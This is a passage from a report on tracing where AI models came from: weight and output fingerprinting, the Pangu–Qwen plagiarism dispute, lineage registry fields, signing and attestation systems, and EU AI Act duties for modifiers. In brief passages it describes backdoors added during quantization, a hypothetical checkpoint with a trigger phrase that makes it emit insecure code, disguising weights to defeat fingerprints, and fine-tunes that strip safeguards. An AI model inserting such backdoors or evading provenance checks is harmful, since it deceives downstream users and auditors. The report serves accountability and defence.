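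That percentage would be much lower in a search of a whole registry, where nearly all models are unrelated to the one in question. Suppose A tests 100,000 models, of which 100 derive from its checkpoint. At the rates Li and colleagues found, the test would flag about 91 of those 100 and about 42 unrelated models, so nearly a third of the flagged models would be unrelated. The 42 is rough because it rests on a single false match, but the example shows why checking one declared parent is much safer than searching for undeclared ones.

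Models can also give similar answers without sharing weights. Zhang and Goldstein point out that models with different origins often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions. If E had trained a new model on answers from A's model, an output test might show a match even though E had copied none of A's weights. This may not matter to someone who wants to know whether the models behave alike, but it would matter under a licence that covers only copies of the weights.

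Researchers are adapting output tests to other situations. *Stemma* (2026) describes one for a tester who can see the source model's word probabilities but gets only ordinary text from the suspect. In *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, Ha, Ding and colleagues compare the images that different models produce from detailed prompts. They report high accuracy on fine-tunes of seven widely used image generators, even with edited images or slightly altered weights.

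### Which model came first

High similarity between A's and B's models could mean that B fine-tuned A's model or that A fine-tuned B's. Cosine similarity and the number of matching answers can't show which, because both measures are symmetric. Upload dates are only a hint, because a lab can publish a fine-tune before its base model.

To tell which of two models is the parent, Li and colleagues use a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. The changes that turn a parent into two of its children are usually unrelated, but the changes that would turn one child into its parent or its sibling overlap, because both involve undoing that child's own fine-tuning.

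The four example weights behave like this, with D's model as the witness:

| Starting point | Directions compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| A's checkpoint | To B's model and to D's model | −0.21 |
| B's model | To A's checkpoint and to D's model | 0.43 |

The starting point with the lower cosine is the likelier parent, so the method picks A.

Li and colleagues tried this on the same 176 models, which came from 16 families. They correctly identified which model was the parent in 95.3% of parent–child pairs with one witness, and in 99.4% with every available witness. The cosine method found the original model in 15 of the 16 families, and a variant that compares only the main directions of change found it in all 16. They checked these results against the parents declared on Hugging Face, which are usually but not always correct.

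The method needs the weights of at least three models with matching structures that are already known to belong to one family. It can go wrong if the child changed very little compared with the witness, or if the two children changed in similar ways. It is also weaker at telling parent-child pairs from sibling pairs, with 82% accuracy when both kinds of pair count equally. If C's merge combined two descendants of A's checkpoint, the method would usually place the merge below A, but it wouldn't identify B and D as the parents.

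*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that infers whole family trees without the models' weights. TRACE needs the probabilities that each model assigns to given texts, which some online services provide. Fine-tuning a model on maths problems raises the probabilities it assigns to their solutions, and its descendants tend to inherit part of that rise.

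Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on maths to get X, then fine-tunes X on translation to get Y. The numbers below show how much better the second model in each row fits the examples from each task than the first (the average change in the logarithm of the probability):

| Possible parent and child | Maths | Translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 0 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| Base → Y | +1.0 | +0.6 | 0.4 |
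| Y → X | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

A true parent should differ from its child on only one task, the one used in the latest fine-tuning. TRACE therefore scores a possible parent by taking the largest rise on any task and subtracting the second-largest rise or the largest fall, whichever is bigger. X scores highest as Y's parent. TRACE calculates this score for every pair of models and picks the tree with the highest total.

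Ogawa and colleagues tested TRACE on 25 small trees they built, each with seven or nine models. Using the actual training examples, TRACE found the correct parent for 74% of the models, a simpler version of TRACE for 84%, and a method based on output similarity for 62%. But outsiders rarely have those examples. With other examples of the same tasks, TRACE fell to 56%, the simpler version to 50% and output similarity to 51%. Picking a parent at random would be right about one time in six in the seven-model trees.

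Those results also assume that the tester knows the original model and all the fine-tuning tasks, and has access to every model in the tree. They don't cover merges. TRACE might help a company check a series of fine-tunes it ordered from a contractor, but it is far from able to reconstruct the family of a popular model on Hugging Face.

### A test on Nemotron and Qwen

Nvidia started some Nemotron models from Alibaba's Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama weights and others from its own. It documents each model's origin, so outsiders can check whether fingerprints match those records. Cisco, which has its own fingerprinting tool, did this in August 2026 with VAIL, whose method compares how models behave. For each Nemotron model that started from Qwen weights, they identified the other models most similar to it.

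| | Cisco | VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| What the method compares | Weights | Behaviour |
| Models in the catalogue | 184 | 1,159 |
| Qwen's share of the catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen's share of the nearest neighbours | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Second share divided by the first | 1.74 | 1.89 |

Both methods also put the three groups of Nemotron models in the expected order. Those with Qwen weights had the most Qwen neighbours, followed by those with Nvidia's weights and then those with Llama weights. Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, didn't show the same consistent surplus of Qwen neighbours.

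The agreement is encouraging because the two methods use different evidence. But nearly 80% of the models closest in weights to these Qwen-derived Nemotron models were not Qwen models. Some of those neighbours may have been other Nemotron models. The figures describe a tendency across a group and wouldn't be enough to identify any one model's parent.

Cisco itself makes a similar point: "Similarity is evidence, not causal proof." Models can behave alike because they share training data or a teacher. That may be the case here, since Qwen models wrote some of the maths problems that Nvidia used to train Nemotron 3 Super. Under Cisco's own rules, a formal claim about a model's origin requires evidence that its weights came from the claimed parent.

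### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

In the Nemotron study, the developer had documented the model's parent. In another case, Huawei disputed a fingerprint result from a group called HonestAGI.

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The model is a mixture of experts (MoE), meaning that only some parts of it are active for each token. A few days later, HonestAGI published *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) on GitHub. The paper claimed that Huawei had made the model by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means converting an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and training it further.

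Yoon and colleagues' evidence was the spread of the weights in each layer, the first of modelDNA's four signals. They calculated the standard deviation of each of the four kinds of attention weights in every layer, which gave four curves per model, then rescaled the curves and correlated them between models. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the 12 models they compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. They found similar patterns in another group of weights, and in a mixture-of-experts model that the Qwen team had openly made from one of its smaller models.

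Huawei denied the claim on 5 July. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the company as saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips and that any open-source code in it was properly licensed and marked. The analysis disappeared from GitHub, but an archived copy remained.

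A correlation of 0.927 is a good reason to investigate, but it is much weaker evidence than a cosine of 0.927 between the weights would be. Each curve has only one point per layer, typically a few dozen, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values. Two smooth curves that rise towards the later layers can correlate strongly even if the models have no common origin.

Later tests of the measure gave mixed results. In a comparison by Zhang and Goldstein, it separated related from unrelated models with 99.6% accuracy. Chen, Shang and Liu found in *Who Built This Model?* (2026) that it recognized models with the same base well, but that its scores for independently developed models overlapped considerably with those for different-sized models from the same series. A cut-off of 0.92 didn't separate these two groups well. They rescaled the scores, so their 0.92 isn't directly comparable with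 the 0.927 for Pangu, but their result is a reason to be careful about relying on a single score in that range.

Yoon and colleagues went beyond their evidence when they accused Huawei of possible "fabrication in technical reporting" and wrote that core contributors were probably aware of misconduct, which a comparison of weights can't establish. Part of their argument was also circular. They took Pangu's reported training on 13 trillion tokens as proof that the fingerprint survives very long training, but that follows only if Pangu came from Qwen, which was the point in dispute.

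Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party was able to rerun the numbers, but both models had public weights, so repeating the calculation was possible in principle. Deciding what the result meant was harder. An empty parent field or a statement from Huawei could not settle that, because both would come from the accused party. Dated copies of Pangu's earliest checkpoints might have helped, because a model trained from scratch should start with random weights, whereas an upcycled one should resemble Qwen most closely at the beginning. The sources on the dispute mention no such copies, so the origin of Pangu Pro MoE remains unresolved on this evidence.

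### What the tests can miss

Weight comparisons can miss changes of depth as well as distillation, which leaves no copied weights to find. SOLAR-10.7B's developers made the 48-layer model by enlarging a 32-layer one, so its layer 40 has no counterpart at the same position in the parent. modelDNA reported "no match" and noted the different number of layers. A reader who saw only the verdict might take SOLAR for an original model. Yoon and colleagues stretch the shorter curve to the length of the longer one, but this works best when the two models change at a similar pace from first layer to last, and is less suitable for a merge that stacks layers from different models.

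A negative result is weakest as evidence when someone wants to hide a model's origin, because they can disguise the model. Most of the accuracy figures above come from models whose makers weren't trying to do this. Nikolić and colleagues don't study deliberate evasion, and *Stemma* assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to defeat the test. Rearranging the weights can defeat three of modelDNA's four signals, though singular values can still reveal the model's origin. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a 2025 study by Nasery and colleagues in which attacks defeated several fingerprints that researchers had considered robust.

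An accuser can also fake a match. *SELF* (2025) reports that some fingerprints depend on the text the tester feeds into the models, and that a dishonest tester can choose text that makes two unrelated models look alike. It is safer to let someone else choose the text, or to use a test that needs no input. *FNF* (2026) found that CKA, a widely used similarity measure, gave consistently high scores even to clearly unrelated models. A high CKA score could impress a court that didn't know this.

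After a false match, a small company might lose customers or face a lawsuit over a model it trained itself, and it may not have kept the records to prove it. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, also consider false claims in which someone presents their own model as the parent of a successful one to gain credit. They suggest that whoever makes the claim should have to supply the evidence, and that a trusted authority should do the testing.

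They also describe how an owner could investigate in stages. If lab A suspected E's product, it could first compare the two models' answers, which requires no cooperation from E. If the result were suspicious enough, A could seek access to the weights through the courts. E would then have a chance to show what it started from before anyone accused it in public.

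## What a stricter lineage registry would have to record

If lab A suspects that E's product descends from its checkpoint, E's best answer is a record from the day it made the model. Such a record today usually consists of a parent's name, if it exists at all. A registry that avoided the problems described so far would need at least six fields:

| Field | What it contains | Problem it addresses |
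|---|---|---|
| Artifact | A hash of each file | Weights that change under the same name |
| Parents | The name and hash of each parent, or "none", or "unknown" | Blank fields that could mean either "none" or "not stated" |
| Operation | What the maker did, with the tool and settings | Labels that don't fit, such as "fine-tune" for a change of format |
| Responsible party | Who made the model and who signed the record | Accounts and repositories that change hands |
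| Dates | When the maker says they made it, and when the registry received the record | Backdated claims |
| Status | Available, replaced or withdrawn, with a reason | Parents that disappear |

Two people can produce files with identical weights but different hashes. For example, the quantizing program in llama.cpp, widely used software for running models on ordinary computers, can write the location of a file on the user's disk into its output. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, avoided this problem when comparing quantized models by hashing each block of weights separately. A registry could store one hash for the file and another for the weights alone.

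The operation field should be open-ended. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that developers use models in too many ways for a fixed set of types. The researchers therefore gave each link a broad label for counting and a free-text description for what the label leaves out. With a field like this, a developer who converted a model to ONNX could choose "other" and describe the conversion.

The status field works only if the registry keeps the entry after the owner deletes the model and never gives the model's name to anyone else. Owners would correct an entry by adding a dated line, so readers could still see the earlier version.

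### An entry for C's merge

In the running example, A replaced its faulty March checkpoint with a corrected file in April. B fine-tuned the March file, and C averaged B's model with D's. C's entry might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

```yaml
name: hobbyist-c/blend-7b
files:
  - name: model.safetensors
    sha256: 91d0...
    weights_only_hash: 7ac3...
parents:
  - name: company-b/support-7b
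    sha256: 5be2...
  - name: d/chat-7b
    sha256: c47a...
operation:
  type: merge
  description: plain average of the two parents
  tool: mergekit 0.1.4
  settings: 0.5 and 0.5 in every layer, bfloat16
other_models_and_data_used: none
made_by: hobbyist-c
signed_by: c@example.org
made_on: 2026-05-04
registered_on: 2026-05-05
status: available
```

The entry does well on the four questions from the start of the report:

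1. Which exact artifact is this? The file hash identifies it, wherever the file is stored. With such hashes, a registry would recognize exact copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the same model even though they have different addresses.
2. What did its maker start from, and what did they do to it? The hash of B's model leads to B's entry, which contains the hash of A's March file. A researcher who finds the security hole in September will know to test that file and not the April one. They can also check C's account by averaging the two parents themselves and comparing the result.
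3. What else comes from the same parent? A can search for the hash of its March file and find B's model, then search for B's hash and find C's. E's product will appear only if E registers it.
4. Who made the change? Somebody who controls the address c@example.org. The entry doesn't give a legal name.

C never checked where D's model came from and doesn't need to, because D's own entry should record that. If D has no entry, the recorded lineage ends there, but an investigator still knows exactly which file to fingerprint.

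If B deletes its fine-tune, the registry marks B's entry "withdrawn" but keeps its hashes, so E can still trace the chain back to A. However, nobody can test B's model without a copy of it.

### Formats that could hold the record

Most of this wouldn't require a new format. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, is a standard way to sign all of a model's files together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file with its hash. If anyone changes the weights or the settings file after signing, verification fails.

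OMS had no field for parent models when it came out in June 2025. Its signature file has a place for extra metadata, but support for it was still to come. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), discusses extending signatures to cover such metadata.

Anyone can sign with OMS, using a company certificate, a key they generated themselves or a Sigstore identity. A self-generated key shows only that the same key signed two files, so users still have to find out whose key it is. With Sigstore, users have to state whose signature they expect, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show, but someone who has never heard of C can't tell whether c@example.org is the right address.

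Some large companies already sign their models. IBM says it signs every Granite 4.0 checkpoint on Hugging Face, and Nvidia signs models in its NGC catalogue, according to Liu and Tsai. We can infer little from this about the thousands of individuals who upload fine-tunes and merges.

Two other formats can describe parents. Both are for bills of materials, like the ones that some Python packages include.

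SPDX (2024), short for System Package Data Exchange, covers AI models and datasets in version 3.0.1. It describes origins as typed relationships between items, such as "ancestorOf" and "trainedOn", and each item can have a hash. C's record could therefore identify both parents exactly. But SPDX's *AI* profile, the part of the standard for AI systems, requires a conclusion about each model's licence and doesn't require its parents to be listed, so a record that omits them can still be valid.

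CycloneDX has a "pedigree" section for a component's history. According to the definition reproduced in erlef's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.Pedigree*, it can list ancestors, descendants and changes, as well as variants "where the exact relation may not be known". A maker who knows that two models are related but not how could record this by listing one as a variant of the other. The current version of CycloneDX, 1.7, became an international standard in December 2025 as Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025).

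The example in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* is a text-to-speech model with one ancestor, base-phoneme-model version 0.9.0. The record links to the parent's model card and to a description of how the parent was made. It omits the parent's hash, although the format allows one, so even in this example readers would have to identify the parent by name and version number.

The best evidence that CycloneDX works for models at scale comes from *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026), in which Erfan, Ryan and Rahman used a free tool to generate CycloneDX records for 97,940 models. The models' makers didn't write or sign those records, so the study doesn't show that publishers have adopted the format.

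C could combine the formats today by writing a CycloneDX file with both parents' hashes, putting it in the same folder as the weights and signing the whole folder with OMS. The signature would then cover C's statement about the parents as well as the model. But no registry is yet set up to receive such files and let people search them by parent.

### What a signature proves

Like a package's attestation, C's signature would show that the holder of C's key made these statements about this exact file, but not that the statements are true. C could sign an entry that leaves out D's model, and the signature would still be valid.

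This matters a lot for quantized models, because the person who shrinks a model often has no connection to the lab that trained it. Liu and Tsai point out that someone could add a backdoor while quantizing a model, then sign the result. The lab's signature on the original and that person's signature on the copy would both be valid, but nothing would connect the two files.

The way to connect a quantized file to its source checkpoint is to repeat the quantization and compare the results. Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, the file format llama.cpp uses. None recorded enough about the computer and software settings for someone else to repeat the quantization reliably, and only 19 named the release of llama.cpp.

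They then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories whose maker had published unusually good information, including the full-precision weights:

| Information used | Files reproduced exactly |
|---|---|
| What the model card gave | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus two missing details, on an Intel-type processor | 7 of 8 |
| The same, plus two missing details, on an Arm processor | 5 of 8 |

One missing detail was the precision of each block of weights. The maker had kept some blocks at higher precision, although a label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests 4-bit weights throughout. The other was how the quantization program rounded calculations like a × b + c, since some processors round once at the end and others round after each step. This tiny difference can change which scale the program picks for a group of weights, and so the numbers it stores.

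Makers also need to publish any calibration data, which the program uses to determine which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one such file from the same text and got values that typically differed by about 0.005%, which was enough to change 141 of the model's 335 blocks. A registry entry for a quantized model should therefore include the hash of the calibration file the maker used.

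If these details were on record, a mismatch would be a reason to suspect tampering, whereas now it could just mean that two honest people used different computers. A perfect match shows only that the copy is faithful, so an exact quantization of C's merge would preserve A's security hole if the merge had it.

### Attesting the training itself

Repeating a fine-tune takes much more compute, and small rounding differences build up over thousands of steps. Several research systems instead produce evidence during training.

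Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even its owner can't secretly interfere with. If B used their system to fine-tune A's checkpoint, it would work like this:

1. The protected environment loads the checkpoint, the training data and the settings, and computes a hash of each.
2. It runs the fine-tuning, using a graphics processor with similar protection.
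3. It computes the hash of the finished model.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing all of the hashes.

B can't name a different parent in that statement, because the hardware measures the file it actually uses. Someone could also link statements by matching the output hash in B's to an input hash in C's.

The measurements took at most about 2% of the time for fine-tuning and 5% for quantization, on models with up to eight billion weights. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B took nearly four and a half hours, of which the measurements added less than four minutes. These figures compare runs on the same protected computer with and without the measurements, so they leave out any slowdown from the protected hardware itself. The tests also used a single graphics processor, and training across many machines remains future work.

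*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that logs every training step without special hardware, recording a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after the step and a hash of the data. The software then reruns a random 1% of the steps to check whether they give the logged result. Whoever checks the log needs the starting weights, which are easy to get if the parent model is public. The practical version assumes that the trainer can't tamper with a scrambled checking program on their own computer, which is hard to rely on if the trainer is determined to cheat.

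*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model they never receive. The company trains on its usual machines but regularly saves the state of the calculation and sends the customer hashes of it. Afterwards, the customer picks random parts of the training to be repeated in a protected environment.

| System | Largest model tested | Extra cost |
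|---|---|---|
| PAL\*M | 8 billion weights, fine-tuning | About 2% more time, on top of the cost of protected hardware |
| Training Witnesses | 2 billion weights, training from scratch | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| AFTUNE | 14 billion weights, fine-tuning | 11–28% more time for the largest model, and at least 179 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples |

The tests used different tasks and equipment, so their overheads aren't directly comparable. At AFTUNE's rate, one pass through 50,000 examples would need more than four terabytes of storage, though the company could delete the data once the customer had finished checking.

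Spot checks catch skipped training more reliably than a single secret change to the weights. In Jin's calculations for an eight-billion-weight model, a customer who checked 5% of the work would have an 87% chance of noticing that the company had skipped a quarter of the training steps. If the company had secretly altered a tenth of the weights at a single step, a customer who checked half of the work would still miss it 25–50% of the time.

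Another approach relies on mathematical proof alone. *Zero-knowledge proofs* can show that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing private data, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies them to fine-tuning. These proofs are still very slow to produce for large models. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needs up to 15 minutes to prove how a 13-billion-weight model produced a single token.

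None of these systems can show whether the training data was harmless or the parent was sound. They also cover only the steps that somebody chose to run through them. If D copied another lab's model, disguised it and then fine-tuned it under attestation, the record would correctly list the disguised copy's hash as the parent but would not identify the original model. To prove that a model had no parent, its maker would have to attest the training from its random initial weights onwards.

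### Models behind an API

The most capable models usually have no public file to hash. Customers send requests through an API, a connection between their software and the company's, and know the model only by its name.

Model names can be ambiguous. OpenAI's "gpt-4o" first pointed to a checkpoint from May 2024 and later to one from August. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024. Both companies also offered dated names, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` and `claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022`, for customers who wanted a fixed version. A dated name helps a customer report which model gave a bad answer, but it doesn't show whether the October model was a further-trained version of the June one or a new model.

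A company could register such a model without releasing it by publishing a hash of the weights, the model's dated name, and the periods when the general name pointed to it. Nobody could reconstruct the weights from the hash. AFTUNE relies on the company publishing such a hash for its base model. In a later dispute, an auditor with access to the weights could use the hash to check that the company had produced the right file.

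Ordinary customers couldn't do that check. They would have to trust that the model answering their requests was the one in the registry, unless the company also let them verify answers. AFTUNE can verify answers by repeating part of the calculation in a protected environment.

When the company retires the model, outsiders can no longer test it at all. The status field should therefore record whether the company has kept the weights. If it has, an auditor could still examine the model after a fault turned up in one of its descendants.

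Customers' fine-tunes are even less visible. Jin and colleagues report that customers have fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models through OpenAI's service. These models are on the company's systems and have no public page. If OpenAI found a fault in a base model, it could in principle look up every fine-tune made from it and warn the customers, which Meta can't do for Llama because anyone can download and change it. But nobody outside OpenAI could see whether the list was complete or whether the warnings had gone out.

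A public registry wouldn't need an entry for each of these fine-tunes. Its operators could instead ask the company to keep the records for a set period and give auditors access. A customer who built a public product on a fine-tune could register the product and name the dated base model.

### Hobbyists, trade secrets and other websites

A long form would put off people who share models in their spare time, many of whom already leave most of the existing form blank. Of the 1.92 million Hugging Face models examined in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), 7.1% named a training dataset. The share was 39% in Erfan's sample, which included only models with more than 100 downloads.

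Software could fill in most of the record, but it would have to do so during training. Erfan and colleagues generated their records after the models were online. Those records averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness, and only about 20% for the part that describes the model's data, limits and risks, because the tool couldn't find information that had never been written down. A training program, however, has to load the parent's weights to start, so it can compute their hash then and save it with the settings. The developer would only have to check the entry and sign it.

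Few hobbyists have the hardware for attested training, so it makes more sense to ask for it where a false record could do serious harm, for example when a company sells a fine-tune to hospitals.

Companies worried that the record would expose trade secrets can publish only hashes of their training data and settings, and show the originals to an investigator if necessary. PAL\*M and Training Witnesses both let a trainer prove claims about a training run without publishing all its details.

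The parent's identity is harder to hide. Anyone can compute the hashes of popular open-weight models, so publishing the hash of a Qwen checkpoint identifies the model. A company could mix in a secret random number before hashing, but then the lab that made the parent couldn't find the fine-tune either. As a compromise, the registry could store the parent's identity privately and pass warnings on to the company, but users of the fine-tune would then have to rely on the company to act on them.

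The hardest objection to answer is that people with something to hide will upload their models elsewhere, or put them straight into a product as E did. A registry can recognize an exact copy from another site by its hash, but not if even one weight has been changed. A state that ran the registry could impose penalties, but only on people within its jurisdiction.

A registry can still make hiding a parent riskier. Someone who leaves the parent field blank today makes no claim. If the field required an answer, someone hiding a parent would have to sign "none" or "unknown", and a fingerprint test could later show that "none" was false. Customers could also refuse models without an entry, but this would work only after honest makers had been persuaded to use the registry, because most models now lack a parent link, many for innocent reasons.

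## Holding those who modify models to account

A lineage record identifies who changed a model and which other models to recheck when something goes wrong. It doesn't establish fault, which depends on what each maker knew, what they did about it and what the law required of them. So far, the law requires little of most people who modify models.

### A recall from A to E

In a second version of the faulty checkpoint example, everyone except E uses the stricter registry. A replaced its March file on 2 April, B published its fine-tune of the March file on 20 April, and C published its merge in May. E quantized the merge in June and built it into a product. In September, a researcher reported the security hole.

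A marks the March file "withdrawn" and finds B's and C's models by their recorded hashes. It tests both with the trigger phrase and gets insecure code from each. B takes its fine-tune down. C has abandoned its account and doesn't reply, but the registry can still put a warning on C's entry.

The recall stops there because E has no entry. A doesn't know the product exists. The warning reaches E only if E revisits C's page, or recorded what it used and follows notices about it.

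If a customer of E later suffers a break-in because of the insecure code, the record gives an investigator a start, but leaves the hardest questions open:

| Maker | What the record shows | What the investigator still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A | It published the faulty file and replaced it a month later | Did A know about the fault when it replaced the file? |
| B | It started from the March file and published after the replacement | Had A told anyone why it replaced the file? |
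| C | It averaged B's and D's models | Could anyone expect a hobbyist to test for this? |
| E | Nothing | What did E start from, and did it see the warning? |

B published 18 days after A replaced the file. Whether B should have started again from the April file depends on what A had written in the status field. B should have done so if A had written "security fault", but had no reason to if A had written nothing.

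Testing every model in the chain can also show where a fault first appears. If A's model wrote safe code and B's didn't, B's training introduced the fault. Even then, B may have bought its training data from a supplier who had tampered with it.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, on the "provider". The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when.

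Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Commission's indicator of such a change is compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used. A modifier normally becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model.

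Some modifiers can't find out or estimate the original figure. They use a fixed threshold:

- For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². The Commission uses 10²³ as its indicator that a model is general-purpose at all.

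An earlier draft was much stricter. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, it set a single threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for all modifications. The Commission now argues for a relative threshold, saying that the same additional data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would be harsher on people who modify large models.

The rule seems not to have changed in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists the changes that the Digital Omnibus package made to the Act in July, and none concerns people who modify models. The Commission's publication page dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025, although Mayer Brown gives two different 2026 dates for them, which could suggest a new version.

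The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they set out how the Commission intends to enforce it.

### Which fine-tunes cross the line

For many language models, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens the model trains on. If A trained its seven-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens, it used about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A third of that is 1.4 × 10²³.

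Here is how five ways of training A's model further would compare with that threshold, the fallback and the 2025 draft:

| Modification | Tokens | FLOP | Share of original | Above the draft threshold? | Above the fallback? | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's fine-tune on 10,000 conversations, three passes | 30 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0003% | No | No | No |
| A law firm's fine-tune on its contracts | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.01% | No | No | No |
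| Further training on medical text | 100 billion | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 1% | Yes | No | No |
| Further training on a new language | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²² | 10% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Very long further training | 4 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | 40% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When the modified model is the same size as the original, P cancels out, so the test is whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. B would have to train on 3.3 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many as it used. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as "primarily forward-looking".

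In the fourth row, the fallback has the odd effect of making the test about four times stricter for a company that doesn't know A's figure. A company that trained A's model on a trillion tokens would be above the threshold without that figure, but well below it if it knew the figure.

Yet the Act doesn't clearly entitle modifiers to the number they need. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must document their computational resources for the authorities. They must also tell companies that build on the model about its intended tasks, technical specifications and training data, but the FAQ doesn't list compute among these disclosures. Many providers of free, open-source models are exempt from both requirements. A modifier can often still estimate the compute if the developer has published the model's size and the number of training tokens.

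The Commission also accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. If the estimates for the original and the modification were both off by that much in opposite directions, a reported share of 25% could be as low as about 13% or as high as about 46%.

### Small fine-tunes that change a lot

The compute used to modify a model is a rough guide to how much its behaviour changes. In tests by Chen and colleagues, jailbreaks succeeded against one fully fine-tuned model 36 percentage points more often than against its parent. A fine-tune that removes a model's safeguards may use no more compute than B's did.

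The Commission's wording can cover such cases, because a significant change in systemic risk is enough to make someone a provider and the one-third figure is only "an indicative criterion". But the FAQ says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they pass one third. Someone who strips out safeguards with a small fine-tune could reasonably conclude from the FAQ that the duties don't apply to them.

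### Many small changes

Suppose B updates its model ten times, each time with 4% of A's original compute. Each update is far below a third, but together they reach 40%. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines don't specify whether to add together the compute used for successive changes. It advises companies to keep a running total, because the Act elsewhere counts compute cumulatively.

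The rule is even less clear when different companies make the changes. If B adds training equal to 30% of A's compute and another company then adds the same amount to B's model, the result has had 60% more training than A's checkpoint, yet neither company has passed the one-third threshold. The second company's percentage also depends on which model counts as the original. Its training is 30% of A's compute, but only 23% of the compute behind B's model, because that total includes B's training.

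C merges models by averaging their weights, which takes a few seconds of arithmetic and no training, so on the plainest reading C isn't a provider, however different the merge is from its parents. The Commission does include the compute that went into the merged weights when the question is whether a model poses systemic risk, but it doesn't spell out what to do when the parents share an ancestor.

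For example, a developer might merge two light fine-tunes of a base model that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The merge is below the 10²⁵ threshold if the base model's compute is counted once, but counting it once for each parent brings the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the law would presume systemic risk. Counting it once makes more sense, since the training happened only once, but a regulator could do so only with a record showing that both parents came from the same base.

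The opposite rule applies to distillation. Compute used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total, but compute used to generate private training data does, including for examples the developer discarded. If B made its model large enough for this to matter, it would need to know how much compute went into generating all its training conversations, whether or not it kept them.

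A parent field can't settle any of this. It would tell a regulator that B started from A's checkpoint, but not whether B used a millionth of A's compute or half of it. The registry entry would need a few more lines:

```yaml
training_compute_this_step: 1.3e18 FLOP
training_compute_parent: 4.2e23 FLOP
method_of_estimate: 6 x weights x tokens
```

With these figures for every step, anyone could add up the changes under either reading of the rule.

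### What the modifier must document

A modifier who becomes a provider needs technical documentation only for the modification, and a copyright policy and public summary of training content only for the data used to make it. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

Anyone who releases the model under a free licence and makes its weights and basic information public does not have to write technical documentation or appoint a representative, but must still have a copyright policy and a training summary.

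The duties are much heavier if the original model posed systemic risk, because the law presumes that the modified model does too. Whoever modified it must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the full set of safety duties, including evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

The Act also defines a model more broadly than a lineage record does. Under the guidelines, anything a provider does to its own model after the main training run starts is part of the same model. A's March and April files would therefore legally be one model, although only one has the fault. Documentation that satisfies the Act might not show an investigator which file B used.

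When a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's API, the Commission decides case by case who modified it. One important factor is who controls the weights, and in such services that is usually the company.

### Who answers for everyone else

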